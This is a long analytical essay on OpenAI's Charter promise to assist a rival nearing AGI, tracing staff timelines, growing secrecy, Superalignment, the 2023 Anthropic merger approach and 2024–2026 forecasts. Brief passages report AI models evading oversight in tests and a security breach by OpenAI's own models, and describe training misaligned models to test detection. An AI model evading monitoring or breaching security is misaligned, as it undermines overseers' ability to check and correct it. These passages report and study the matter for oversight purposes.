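In February 2020, Hao (2020) published the first figure for when OpenAI's staff as a whole expected AGI, in her MIT Technology Review profile *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*. Hao reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Most saw the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely. Half the laboratory thought AGI was likely to arrive within 15 years, or by about 2035.

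That is later than the private estimates of Sutskever (2023 to 2025) and Brockman (within ten years of January 2018). But those two were describing how soon AGI could arrive, while the employees were predicting when it probably would, so a person could agree with Brockman and still vote for 2035.

Judging by the vote, much of the staff still had short timelines. If a person's median is 15 years and the chance of AGI is the same each year until it arrives, the chance within ten years is 1 − 2^(−10/15), or 37 percent. The staff's median was also decades earlier than that of the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, though that survey set a harder standard than the Charter's.

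This comparison has limits. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a laboratory that is trying to build it. A vote held partly for fun may also encourage bold answers, and Hao's summary does not specify whether the staff used the Charter's definition of AGI. The result came almost two years after the Charter, and the staff had changed since then, so it can't show what the people who approved the text believed in April 2018.

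It does show that most employees saw the two-year condition as remote, since a 15-year median implies only about a 9 percent chance of AGI within two years. Half the staff expected AGI to take more than 15 years.

### Pay, secrecy and the Charter

Hao found that OpenAI took the Charter seriously as a code of conduct and tied employees' pay to how well they followed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted the pay policy in its summary of her profile. The policy probably did more to make people learn the text than to make the assist clause credible, because an engineer can share safety research or avoid a conflict of interest, but only the leadership can decide to stop competing with a rival.

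Hao also described a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it operated. She wrote that it was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees." *OpenAI Under Fire*, which summarizes her findings, mentions that OpenAI kept some projects quiet, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and barred them from talking to the press. Some AI researchers thought her tone was harsher than her evidence justified, since many technology companies have similar rules.

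The publishing provision still doesn't easily explain those rules. OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and withholding GPT-2 fits that prediction well. But a ban on talking to journalists protects a company's reputation or its commercial plans. By 2020 OpenAI was becoming less open for reasons the Charter hadn't mentioned, although Karpathy and Sutskever had discussed some of them privately years earlier.

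### GPT-3 behind a paid interface

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, nearly 120 times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI had predicted that more computing power and data would improve performance on such tasks. GPT-3 was good evidence for that prediction, and it gave people who thought scaling could lead to AGI a reason to expect it sooner.

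The GPT-3 paper described the model's design and training in detail, so OpenAI was still publishing its science. But OpenAI did not release the model. In June it began offering paid access through an interface that let approved customers send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers and receive a reply.

OpenAI said the income would help pay for its research, and that only large companies had the equipment to run such a big model themselves. It also argued that an interface made misuse easier to handle, because OpenAI could cut off a customer who broke the rules. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The safety argument is a good one, and OpenAI had no such control over GPT-2.

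The interface was also a product. In March 2019 OpenAI had written that it could create the most value by working only on new technology, "not commercial products," and that its daily work would not change, but it released the interface 15 months later. In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3, which gave it access to the underlying model while everyone else had to use the interface. Safety can't fully explain that arrangement, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and equally careful organizations could not get the same access.

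OpenAI had published its evidence at each stage of GPT-2's release and eventually released the full model, but it set out no such plan for GPT-3. The Charter's publishing provision is too loose to settle whether this was consistent with it, because OpenAI predicted there that it would publish less but did not promise that safety would be the only reason. Three years later, OpenAI withheld far more about GPT-4.

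### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. A forum post from the time, summarized by Longterm Wiki, listed several other departures, including Clark and the safety researchers Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. OpenAI wrote that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and wished them well.

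The project became Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei, his sister Daniela, Clark, Olah and several others founded in early 2021. (Christiano started a separate research organization.) Three of Anthropic's founders were among the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, and another, Tom Brown, was listed first on the GPT-3 paper.

Amodei said in a 2024 interview that the group left to pursue its own vision of how to build powerful AI carefully, and he denied that it left because of Microsoft, as outsiders often assumed. Either way, people who had been working on safety at OpenAI now had a reason to build a competing laboratory.

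In 2018 OpenAI's main rival had been DeepMind, and Brockman and Sutskever distrusted its leader. Anthropic's founders had helped set OpenAI's own standards on values and safety, so OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that Anthropic was not value-aligned or safety-conscious enough for the assist clause to apply. Later readers of the Charter named Anthropic as an obvious candidate for assistance.

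The split also made a race more likely, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually increases the danger. This was still a distant concern in early 2021, because Anthropic had no product or published model and OpenAI had no reason to think it was two years from AGI.

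## 2021 to 2023: secrecy, a restated promise and an approach to Anthropic

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within about two months an estimated 100 million people were using it. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and Anthropic opened its own, Claude, to customers in March. The Charter had warned of a race among developers close to AGI, but these three companies began racing for customers earlier, when none of them claimed to be close.

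### The promise as Altman restated it

On February 24, 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by Altman on how the company meant to handle more powerful systems. He mentioned the assist clause in a passage about OpenAI's structure, alongside the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control. He described the clause as a commitment to help other organizations "to advance safety," rather than race them, in the late stage of AGI development.

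Altman's sentence keeps the idea of not racing near the end, but it omits the two-year condition and does not specify when the late stage begins. It also omits the requirement that the other project be value-aligned and safety-conscious. Under the Charter, OpenAI would assist the rival project itself, whereas helping others "to advance safety" could mean little more than sharing safety research. Altman was summarizing the Charter, not amending it, so the original promise still stood. But this was the second loose paraphrase in four years, after the merger wording of 2019.

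Altman also defined AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." The Charter's test is whether a system outperforms people at most paid work. A system could plausibly pass Altman's test first, because it could be smarter than people and still be unable to do a job from start to finish without supervision.

Altman wrote that AGI could arrive soon or far in the future, which was no more specific than the Charter's "uncertain." He was more definite about takeoff, meaning how quickly the first AGI would lead to much more powerful systems. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. One reason was that developers might find it easier to coordinate if AGI came sooner. The other was "compute overhang," which is computing power that exists but that AI developers aren't yet using. If research stalls for twenty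 years while chips keep getting cheaper, whoever then finds the right algorithm can immediately run it on an enormous scale, and its abilities may jump. If developers instead build AGI as soon as the hardware allows, they have no such reserve, and further progress has to wait for more chips.

This is a view about which timeline would be safer, and it doesn't imply that the short one is likely. It is in tension with the Charter, in which OpenAI worried about having too little time for safety. Another weakness is that successful AI products lead companies to build more chips and data centers, so a laboratory that hurries may add to the overhang it hopes to avoid. The argument was also convenient for OpenAI, which had just released the fastest-growing product in its industry.

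Altman wrote in a footnote that it was lucky AGI seemed to need huge amounts of computing power, because the world would then know who was working on it. That would make the assist clause somewhat easier to apply, but people still wouldn't know how close each developer was to AGI.

Altman also thought that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures," and that the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He set no date or threshold for either.

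Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil issuing an excellent statement on climate change, promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, since Altman wrote that OpenAI was already becoming more cautious, but it does capture a problem with the assist clause: OpenAI has no obligation under it until OpenAI itself decides the moment has come. Chloe Xiang's Vice article *OpenAI Is Everything It Promised Not to Be* (2023) focused more on promises from before the Charter, such as sharing code freely and not seeking profits, which she no longer saw the company keeping.

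### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-4 less than three weeks after Altman's essay. In 2020 it had described GPT-3's design and training in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to 98 pages with its appendices, but it contains none of the following:

- the model's design, including its size
- the hardware
- the amount of computing power used in training
- how OpenAI put together the training data
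- the training method

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding technical details. The Charter's publishing provision had mentioned safety and security but not competition. OpenAI still published a long account of the model's risks, and it planned to give some outside parties more technical detail so that they could advise it on how to weigh these reasons against the scientific value of openness.

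The secrecy affected even the results OpenAI was proudest of. It had found that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, using a curve of this form:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

*C* is the computing power used in training and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The constant *c* is the part of the loss that remains however much computing power a developer adds. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But in the published graph, OpenAI set GPT-4's computing power to 1 and showed the other models' computing power as fractions of that, so a rival could see that the method worked without learning how big the training run had been.

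Predictions like these matter for the two-year condition because a laboratory that can forecast its next model's performance has some warning. But OpenAI acknowledged that certain abilities were still hard to predict, and nobody knows what loss would correspond to AGI. GPT-4's scores were also very uneven. It scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was below the 5th percentile.

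The warning would also reach only the laboratory itself. If every developer withholds as much as OpenAI did, none of them can easily tell when a rival has passed the Charter's threshold.

### Sutskever's defence

Sutskever said the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment," Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*. He said safety would become a reason later, when models could easily do serious harm. He also told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," according to Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. The following month, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) presented a clip in which he argued that open-sourcing powerful future models would be irresponsible, but that current capability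 was "not that high."

Vincent also asked Sutskever why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing. "We were wrong," Sutskever answered. "Flat out, we were wrong." If AGI was eventually going to be extremely potent, he said, open-sourcing it made no sense. That answer made the change look more sudden than it was, and it is hard to reconcile with his email of January 2016, in which he had already planned for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI.

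The critics mostly objected to the secrecy's effects on people outside OpenAI. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that users needed to know what data a model had learned from to judge where it would fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that a company had every right to keep its methods secret but thought OpenAI had set a bad precedent, because outside researchers couldn't suggest fixes for a model they knew nothing about. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about power becoming concentrated in a few companies, and wanted independent third parties to have more say in what companies release.

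Others suspected that OpenAI was afraid of copyright lawsuits. Sutskever replied that training data was a form of technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason it kept the model's size secret. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data included no pirated material.

So critics who saw a commercial decision largely agreed with OpenAI's chief scientist. He conceded that there was merit in letting more people study the models, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access to do so. OpenAI could have defended commercial secrecy under the Charter's "Technical leadership" heading, since a laboratory that must stay at the frontier has a reason to keep its methods from competitors, but it didn't make that argument in the GPT-4 report. The Charter's publishing provision was right that OpenAI would publish less but, at least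 in 2023, wrong about the main reason.

### Superalignment

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI gave its clearest public estimate so far of when very powerful AI might arrive. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, seemed far off but that "we believe it could arrive this decade." They explained in a footnote that they chose the word "superintelligence" to indicate a much higher level of capability than AGI.

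If superintelligence could arrive by the end of 2029, then AGI presumably could too, and probably sooner. OpenAI's own announcement was therefore more aggressive than anything in the Charter. But "could" does not specify a probability, and OpenAI added in a footnote that there was a lot of uncertainty about the speed of progress over the next few years. Even if "could" meant a 50 percent chance within six and a half years, and the chance were the same every year, superintelligence would have had only about a 19 percent chance of arriving by July 2025. The chance of AGI would have been higher, but the announcement does not imply that it was above 50 percent.

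Sutskever and Leike aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people within four years, by mid-2027. Developers were then training chatbots partly by having people rate the chatbots' answers, but people can't reliably rate the work of something much smarter than they are. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. To do this, the new team would use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the models, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests caught them.

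OpenAI set the four-year target for its safety work, not as a forecast of AGI, although a machine that could replace a human alignment researcher would itself be a large step toward AGI. In January 2018, Brockman had expected OpenAI to solve safety in broad outline within three years. Five and a half years later, OpenAI wrote that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent system.

OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over the four years. It also planned to share the results broadly and considered helping to make other companies' models safe an important part of the work. These plans match Altman's February paraphrase of the assist clause quite well, and OpenAI could carry them out without competing any less.

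The promise of computing power was vague. Fortune (2024) reported that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 20 percent in total, at 5 percent a year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20 percent.

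In May 2024, ten months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." He joined Anthropic two weeks later.

### The approach to Anthropic

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. The four directors who made the decision were Sutskever; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. That weekend they discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic.

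Palazzolo published the first report, *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, on Monday. It cited a person with direct knowledge who said the board had approached Dario Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. Two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that he had also declined the merger (*OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, 2023). All these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI declined to comment.

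Sutskever described the talks in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact, but he remembered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it, but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive," and recalled Toner as the most supportive. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that, according to Sutskever, Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement." The talks ended when Anthropic raised what Sutskever called "practical obstacles." The Marketing AI Institute, a training company that summarized the deposition, guessed that these involved the two companies' agreements with investors. That is plausible, since Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon in Anthropic.

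Toner publicly disputed part of this account and denied that she had arranged the board's call with Anthropic. The jury heard her testimony in May 2026. She confirmed that the board had discussed the merger and Amodei as chief executive, according to Field and Lopatto (2026) in The Verge. "I thought it was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options," she said.

By all accounts, OpenAI's directors considered a merger with Amodei in charge, and nothing came of it. How far the talks went is less clear. Palazzolo wrote at the time that she couldn't tell whether the proposal had led to any serious discussion, while Sutskever remembered excitement followed by obstacles. The press reports and the deposition don't really conflict on Anthropic's answer, since it could well have been excited at first and still declined, but they do conflict on who made the first approach. The anonymous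 sources, speaking within days of the event, said it was the board. Sutskever testified under oath, but he was recalling a chaotic weekend two years later and admitted that he wasn't sure. The board probably made the first approach, though which director did so is unknown.

### Whether this was the assist clause in action

A merger under Amodei would have looked a lot like the Charter's promise from the outside. OpenAI would have stopped competing with a laboratory known for its concern about safety and put its staff and computers under that laboratory's leader. The resemblance is weaker when the clause is taken piece by piece:

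| What the clause describes | November 2023 |
|---|---|
| The rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious | At least one director seems to have thought so. In October Toner had co-written a paper crediting Anthropic with holding back Claude to avoid speeding up a race |
| The rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI does | OpenAI was ahead, since most people considered GPT-4 stronger than Anthropic's best model |
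| The rival has, for example, a better-than-even chance of success within two years | No participant is known to have claimed this |
| OpenAI stops competing and starts assisting | The merger would have ended the competition, under Anthropic's chief executive |

The directors gave a different reason for their actions. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that December that the goal in firing Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (interview summarized in Fortune, 2023). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*, tied the firing to the board's concerns about his honesty. In her trial testimony, Toner called the merger one of several difficult options, which suggests the board was looking for a way to keep the company running. None of these statements mentions the Charter's clause or a rival's progress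 toward AGI.

The other candidates for the job are even better evidence that the board was not applying the assist clause. Palazzolo reported in a newsletter for The Information that the board had approached four people about becoming chief executive: Amodei; Nat Friedman, who used to run the software site GitHub; Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI; and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who took the post on an interim basis. None of the other three ran a laboratory that was competing to build AGI, so the clause would have given the board no reason to approach them.

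Palazzolo did see a connection with safety. She thought Amodei made some sense as a choice because he had left OpenAI over its rush to commercialize, and similar disagreements had preceded Altman's firing. That was her interpretation rather than a director's stated reason, and Amodei gives a different account of why he left. The board, having just fired Altman, may also simply have thought of someone who had wanted him out years earlier. Willison's *22nd November 2023* (2023) quotes a New York Times report that Amodei and other researchers had once asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and had left after they failed.

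The closest anyone came to claiming that AGI was near was in a Reuters report that week. It described a letter in which OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery connected with a project called Q*. The Verge reported that the board had never received such a letter. Even if it had, the discovery was OpenAI's, so it would have been a reason for Anthropic to stop competing with OpenAI, not for OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic. Sutskever, who by other accounts believed that summer that AGI was imminent, was the director who opposed the merger.

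The approach was therefore probably an attempt to find a new leader during a crisis rather than an application of the clause. The merger came up because the leader the board wanted already had a company. The directors' understanding of OpenAI's mission may still have influenced the approach. In the Charter, OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if it helps someone else build safe and beneficial AGI, and Toner and McCauley had both reviewed drafts of Altman's February essay, which restated the clause. When executives warned that the company would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed that exchange in his deposition. Directors who thought this way would have found it easier to consider handing the company to a rival, whether or not they had the clause in mind.

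The episode also exposed a difficulty with the clause unrelated to forecasting AGI. To stop competing and assist a rival, the nonprofit's board would need most of OpenAI's employees to go along with it, since their work is much of what OpenAI would have to offer. The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, and perhaps to pursue a merger. But more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and he was back in charge within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

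## 2024 to 2026: has the two-year condition been met?

In December 2024 Altman guessed that AGI would arrive "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less," Heath reported in The Verge. He expected life to go on much as before once someone built AGI, and a long stretch to pass before superintelligence. He thought many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised would arise after AGI.

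This is a problem for the assist clause, which depends on how close a rival is to AGI. If the danger comes with superintelligence, a promise to stop racing just before AGI applies too early, and the Charter includes no second promise for the period before superintelligence.

### Dates from OpenAI's leaders

In January 2025, Altman came closest to giving a date for the Charter's kind of AGI. He wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it," which presumably refers to the Charter's definition or something like it. In an interview the same month, he suggested that AGI might arrive during the US presidential term ending in January 2029, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a TIME article. Even if he meant that AGI would probably arrive by then, he was allowing four years, so his forecast would not put AGI within two years until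 about January 2027.

He also had a reason to sound confident. Futurism observed that the claim fitted OpenAI's business proposition that it could build economically compelling AI if it got enough money and computing power. But Fortune (2025) reported that he tried to lower expectations when rumours spread that month that OpenAI had already made a breakthrough.

Most of his other dates were for something other than AGI. He had written that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days," which means roughly 2030 to 2033 if "a few" is two or three. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people cannot, according to Fortune (2025). A system could meet that forecast by proving hard theorems, even if it could not do most jobs.

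In October 2025, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, said he expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also wrote that it was making strong progress toward building an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

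Meeting the first target on time makes the second more believable, although OpenAI both defined the target and measured the result. But an automated AI researcher would not be AGI as the Charter defines it, because research is only one occupation and OpenAI intends the system to work under human supervision. It might bring AGI closer if it sped up AI research enough, which is presumably why OpenAI wants it. OpenAI cautioned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than the increase in code written or experiments run would suggest, because other parts of the work and the supply of computing power could limit it.

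### From "very close" to "the AGI era"

Altman went further in a Forbes profile in early 2026, saying, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he said he meant this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one, and that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs." Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces both remarks. The correction should count for more because he made it after he had time to think, but he gave no date for the breakthroughs.

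That July he declared that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who disagreed that a recent security breach by OpenAI's own models proved this. Taken literally, Altman's claim would imply that AGI had arrived too, but neither it nor his earlier remark to Forbes was a measurement of paid work.

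Brockman made the most direct claim at a September 3 briefing on OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Axios quoted his closing words in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to a report quoted by the technology writer Siegler.

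OpenAI's president expressed a personal opinion, and the company did not claim to have met the Charter's definition of AGI. The Australian Computer Society reported that AI experts questioned that opinion.

OpenAI's own figures give some reason to doubt that its systems were "highly autonomous," as the Charter requires. In *Research acceleration*, published three days after the briefing, OpenAI reported that in the previous six months people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. Most of this data predates Astra's release, so it doesn't rule out a sudden improvement. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

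Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* also objected that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks, out of both the launch announcement and the accompanying safety document. GDPval covers 44 occupations and comes closer to the Charter's definition than tests of mathematics or puzzles do. As the article acknowledges, a high score would not have settled the matter, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs lasting months. Still, it would have been better evidence than the near-perfect scores on mathematics and hacking tests that OpenAI published.

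Altman was less specific on December 1, when he predicted that by the end of 2027 people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed," according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*. He said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knew of in the universe, but gave no date for AGI.

### What the rivals and outside forecasters expected

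In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, the shortest timeline in any formal forecast from the main laboratories. It meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use a computer as a remote worker would, and work on their own for days or weeks. Such systems could probably do most office work, which is much of what the Charter calls AGI, but the forecast does not clearly cover nursing, construction or other physical jobs.

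Google DeepMind's leaders were more cautious. In January 2026 Hassabis still estimated a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including scientific creativity. His co-founder Shane Legg has long estimated a 50 percent chance by 2028 of what he calls "minimal AGI," a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. Minimal AGI might fall short of the Charter's definition, since many valuable jobs require more than ordinary ability.

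People outside the laboratories often expected a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, its median expert expected it in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. As in the 2016 survey of researchers, "every" is stricter than the Charter's "most," though this definition leaves out physical work. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

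The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, relies more on measured trends. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimated that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 40 to 64 in two years, from one day's work to projects of two to three months. This makes a short timeline easier to believe, but the trend covers only software tasks. Even if it continues, forecasters would still have to judge how much of the economy's other work such a system could do.

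### The argument that OpenAI must yield

In March 2026 a post on the personal blog mlumiste argued that OpenAI's Charter obliged it to stop competing and help whoever was leading. The post cited Altman's public dates for AGI, which suggested it was near, and a public ranking that placed rivals' models ahead of OpenAI's. The argument circulated again in June, and OpenAI does not seem to have answered it publicly either time.

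OpenAI could not easily reply that the promise was obsolete. Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that, according to a comparison on index.vn, leave out the promise to step aside for a rival, but it did not withdraw the Charter at that time.

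The obvious weakness in the argument is that Altman was mostly talking about OpenAI. "We know how to build AGI" is a claim about his own company's chances, but the clause depends on a rival's. If OpenAI has a 70 percent chance of building AGI within two years and its best rival has a 20 percent chance, AGI is probably near, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to help anyone.

The ranking is supposed to fill this gap. If OpenAI thinks it will probably build AGI within two years, and a rival is at least as far along, then OpenAI ought to think the rival will probably succeed too. This inference is reasonable, and OpenAI would have trouble rejecting it without explaining why its own prospects were so much better. But it holds only if Altman meant that AGI was more likely than not within two years, and if the ranking shows who is closer to AGI.

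On the first, Altman's public statements before March 2026 don't go far enough. His clearest date was the end of the presidential term, nearly three years away when he posted it. His phrase "very close to it" in the Forbes profile sounds like less than two years, but he withdrew it as a literal claim within days. Critics can fairly accuse him of using the most exciting version of his forecast to promote the company and a more modest one when challenged. That inconsistency is a good reason to ask him for a probability, but it isn't enough to infer one.

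### What a lead in the rankings shows

A small lead in a ranking is weak evidence that a company is closer to AGI. In one popular kind of ranking, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and each model gets a rating like a chess player's. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, the share of votes it should win is:

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 20-point lead therefore means winning about 53 percent of the votes, and a 50-point lead about 57 percent. Users may notice the difference, but they vote on short answers. A model could be slightly better at short answers without being any better at working alone for a month, which is closer to what the Charter's definition requires.

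Rankings also compare only released models. OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra by July 2026 and released it in September, so an August ranking would have left out what may have been its best system. Rankings leave out its rivals' unreleased models too. The gap between the companies' unreleased models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones, or a different company could be ahead.

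Rankings can also change quickly. Six months after the March post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the new model the world's "most intelligent and aligned." This is advertising, but it shows why rankings would be a poor trigger for the clause. OpenAI would have had to step aside in the spring for a rival that, by its own account, it had overtaken by the autumn.

A large, lasting lead on realistic work would be much better evidence. If one company's system could do most of the tasks in dozens of occupations without help, and no other company's could do half of them a year later, it would be hard to deny that the first company was closer to AGI. The March argument doesn't show such a lead.

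### Whether anyone gave a rival better-than-even odds

None of the forecasts from 2024 to 2026 gives a particular rival of OpenAI a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic's March 2025 filing comes closest, because "late 2026 or early 2027" was within two years and "expect" normally means more likely than not. But Anthropic forecast when such systems would emerge, without promising to build the first one itself.

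How much this matters depends on what "success" means in the Charter. Suppose three companies are equally far along, and there is a 70 percent chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. If success means being first, each has about a 23 percent chance, and none meets the condition. If it means building AGI at all, each might have a 60 percent chance and so meet it, because the companies use similar methods and the second and third could follow within months. OpenAI did not explain which it meant, though "before we do" in the sentence introducing the clause suggests that being ahead matters.

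Taken at face value, Anthropic's filing would have given OpenAI's directors at least a reason in 2025 to look into whether the condition had been met. They would have needed to ask Anthropic how likely it thought it was to succeed, and why. OpenAI has not announced any such inquiry. It may have made one privately, or its directors may have thought the forecast too optimistic, as most forecasters outside the laboratories would have.

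The words "typical" and "might" make the two-year condition only an example, so it never bound OpenAI to act at a 51 percent chance of success. OpenAI could still be obliged to act at 45 percent, because it committed to help a suitable project that "comes close." If OpenAI believed that a careful rival was clearly ahead and had a 40 percent chance of success by 2028, it would be hard for OpenAI to argue in good faith that the rival was not close.

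### Who would decide

OpenAI has defined AGI more precisely when money depended on it. Its partnership with Microsoft long included a term that would have ended some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, and Willison traced how the test for this changed. The Information reported in 2024 that an agreement from the previous year counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than the Charter's definition, but it measures commercial success. A company could make $100 billion from a very good office assistant that isn't AGI, or build AGI and earn less because it gave most of the benefits away.

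In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The contract's AGI definition and process were still in place in February 2026. On April 27, 2026, the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

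The panel is the closest OpenAI has come to accepting a judge, but it would not have helped much with the assist clause. It was meant to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, using evidence OpenAI could provide, whereas applying the clause requires forecasting what a competitor will do over the next two years, using secrets the competitor might not want to share. Still, OpenAI could have asked a similar panel to review its rivals' progress once a year. The Charter names nobody to judge whether the two-year condition has been met, so the decision falls to OpenAI, which has more to lose than anyone from deciding that it has.

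The requirement that the rival be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" has the same problem. Anthropic is still the most plausible candidate, given who founded it. But according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Without that information, it would struggle to judge which rivals are careful enough to help.

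OpenAI is also a poor judge of how it compares with its rivals. It called Astra the most aligned model in the world, yet acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, as Axios reported. A model can behave well and still be hard to check, but a rival could reasonably give more weight to monitoring and conclude that its own model was safer. Nobody outside the two companies has the authority to settle that disagreement.

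### How the answer changes with the forecaster

If we again assume that the chance of AGI is the same every year, we can convert a forecaster's median into a chance of AGI within two years. The first three rows below use this method, while the last two accept the speakers' claims as stated.

| Forecast | AGI or something else | Chance within two years of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, June 2026 | Expert-level at every mainly non-physical occupation | About 5% |
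| Hassabis, January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | About 25% |
| Legg, December 2025 | Ordinary human mental abilities | About 37% |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Nobel-level "powerful AI" | Above 50% |
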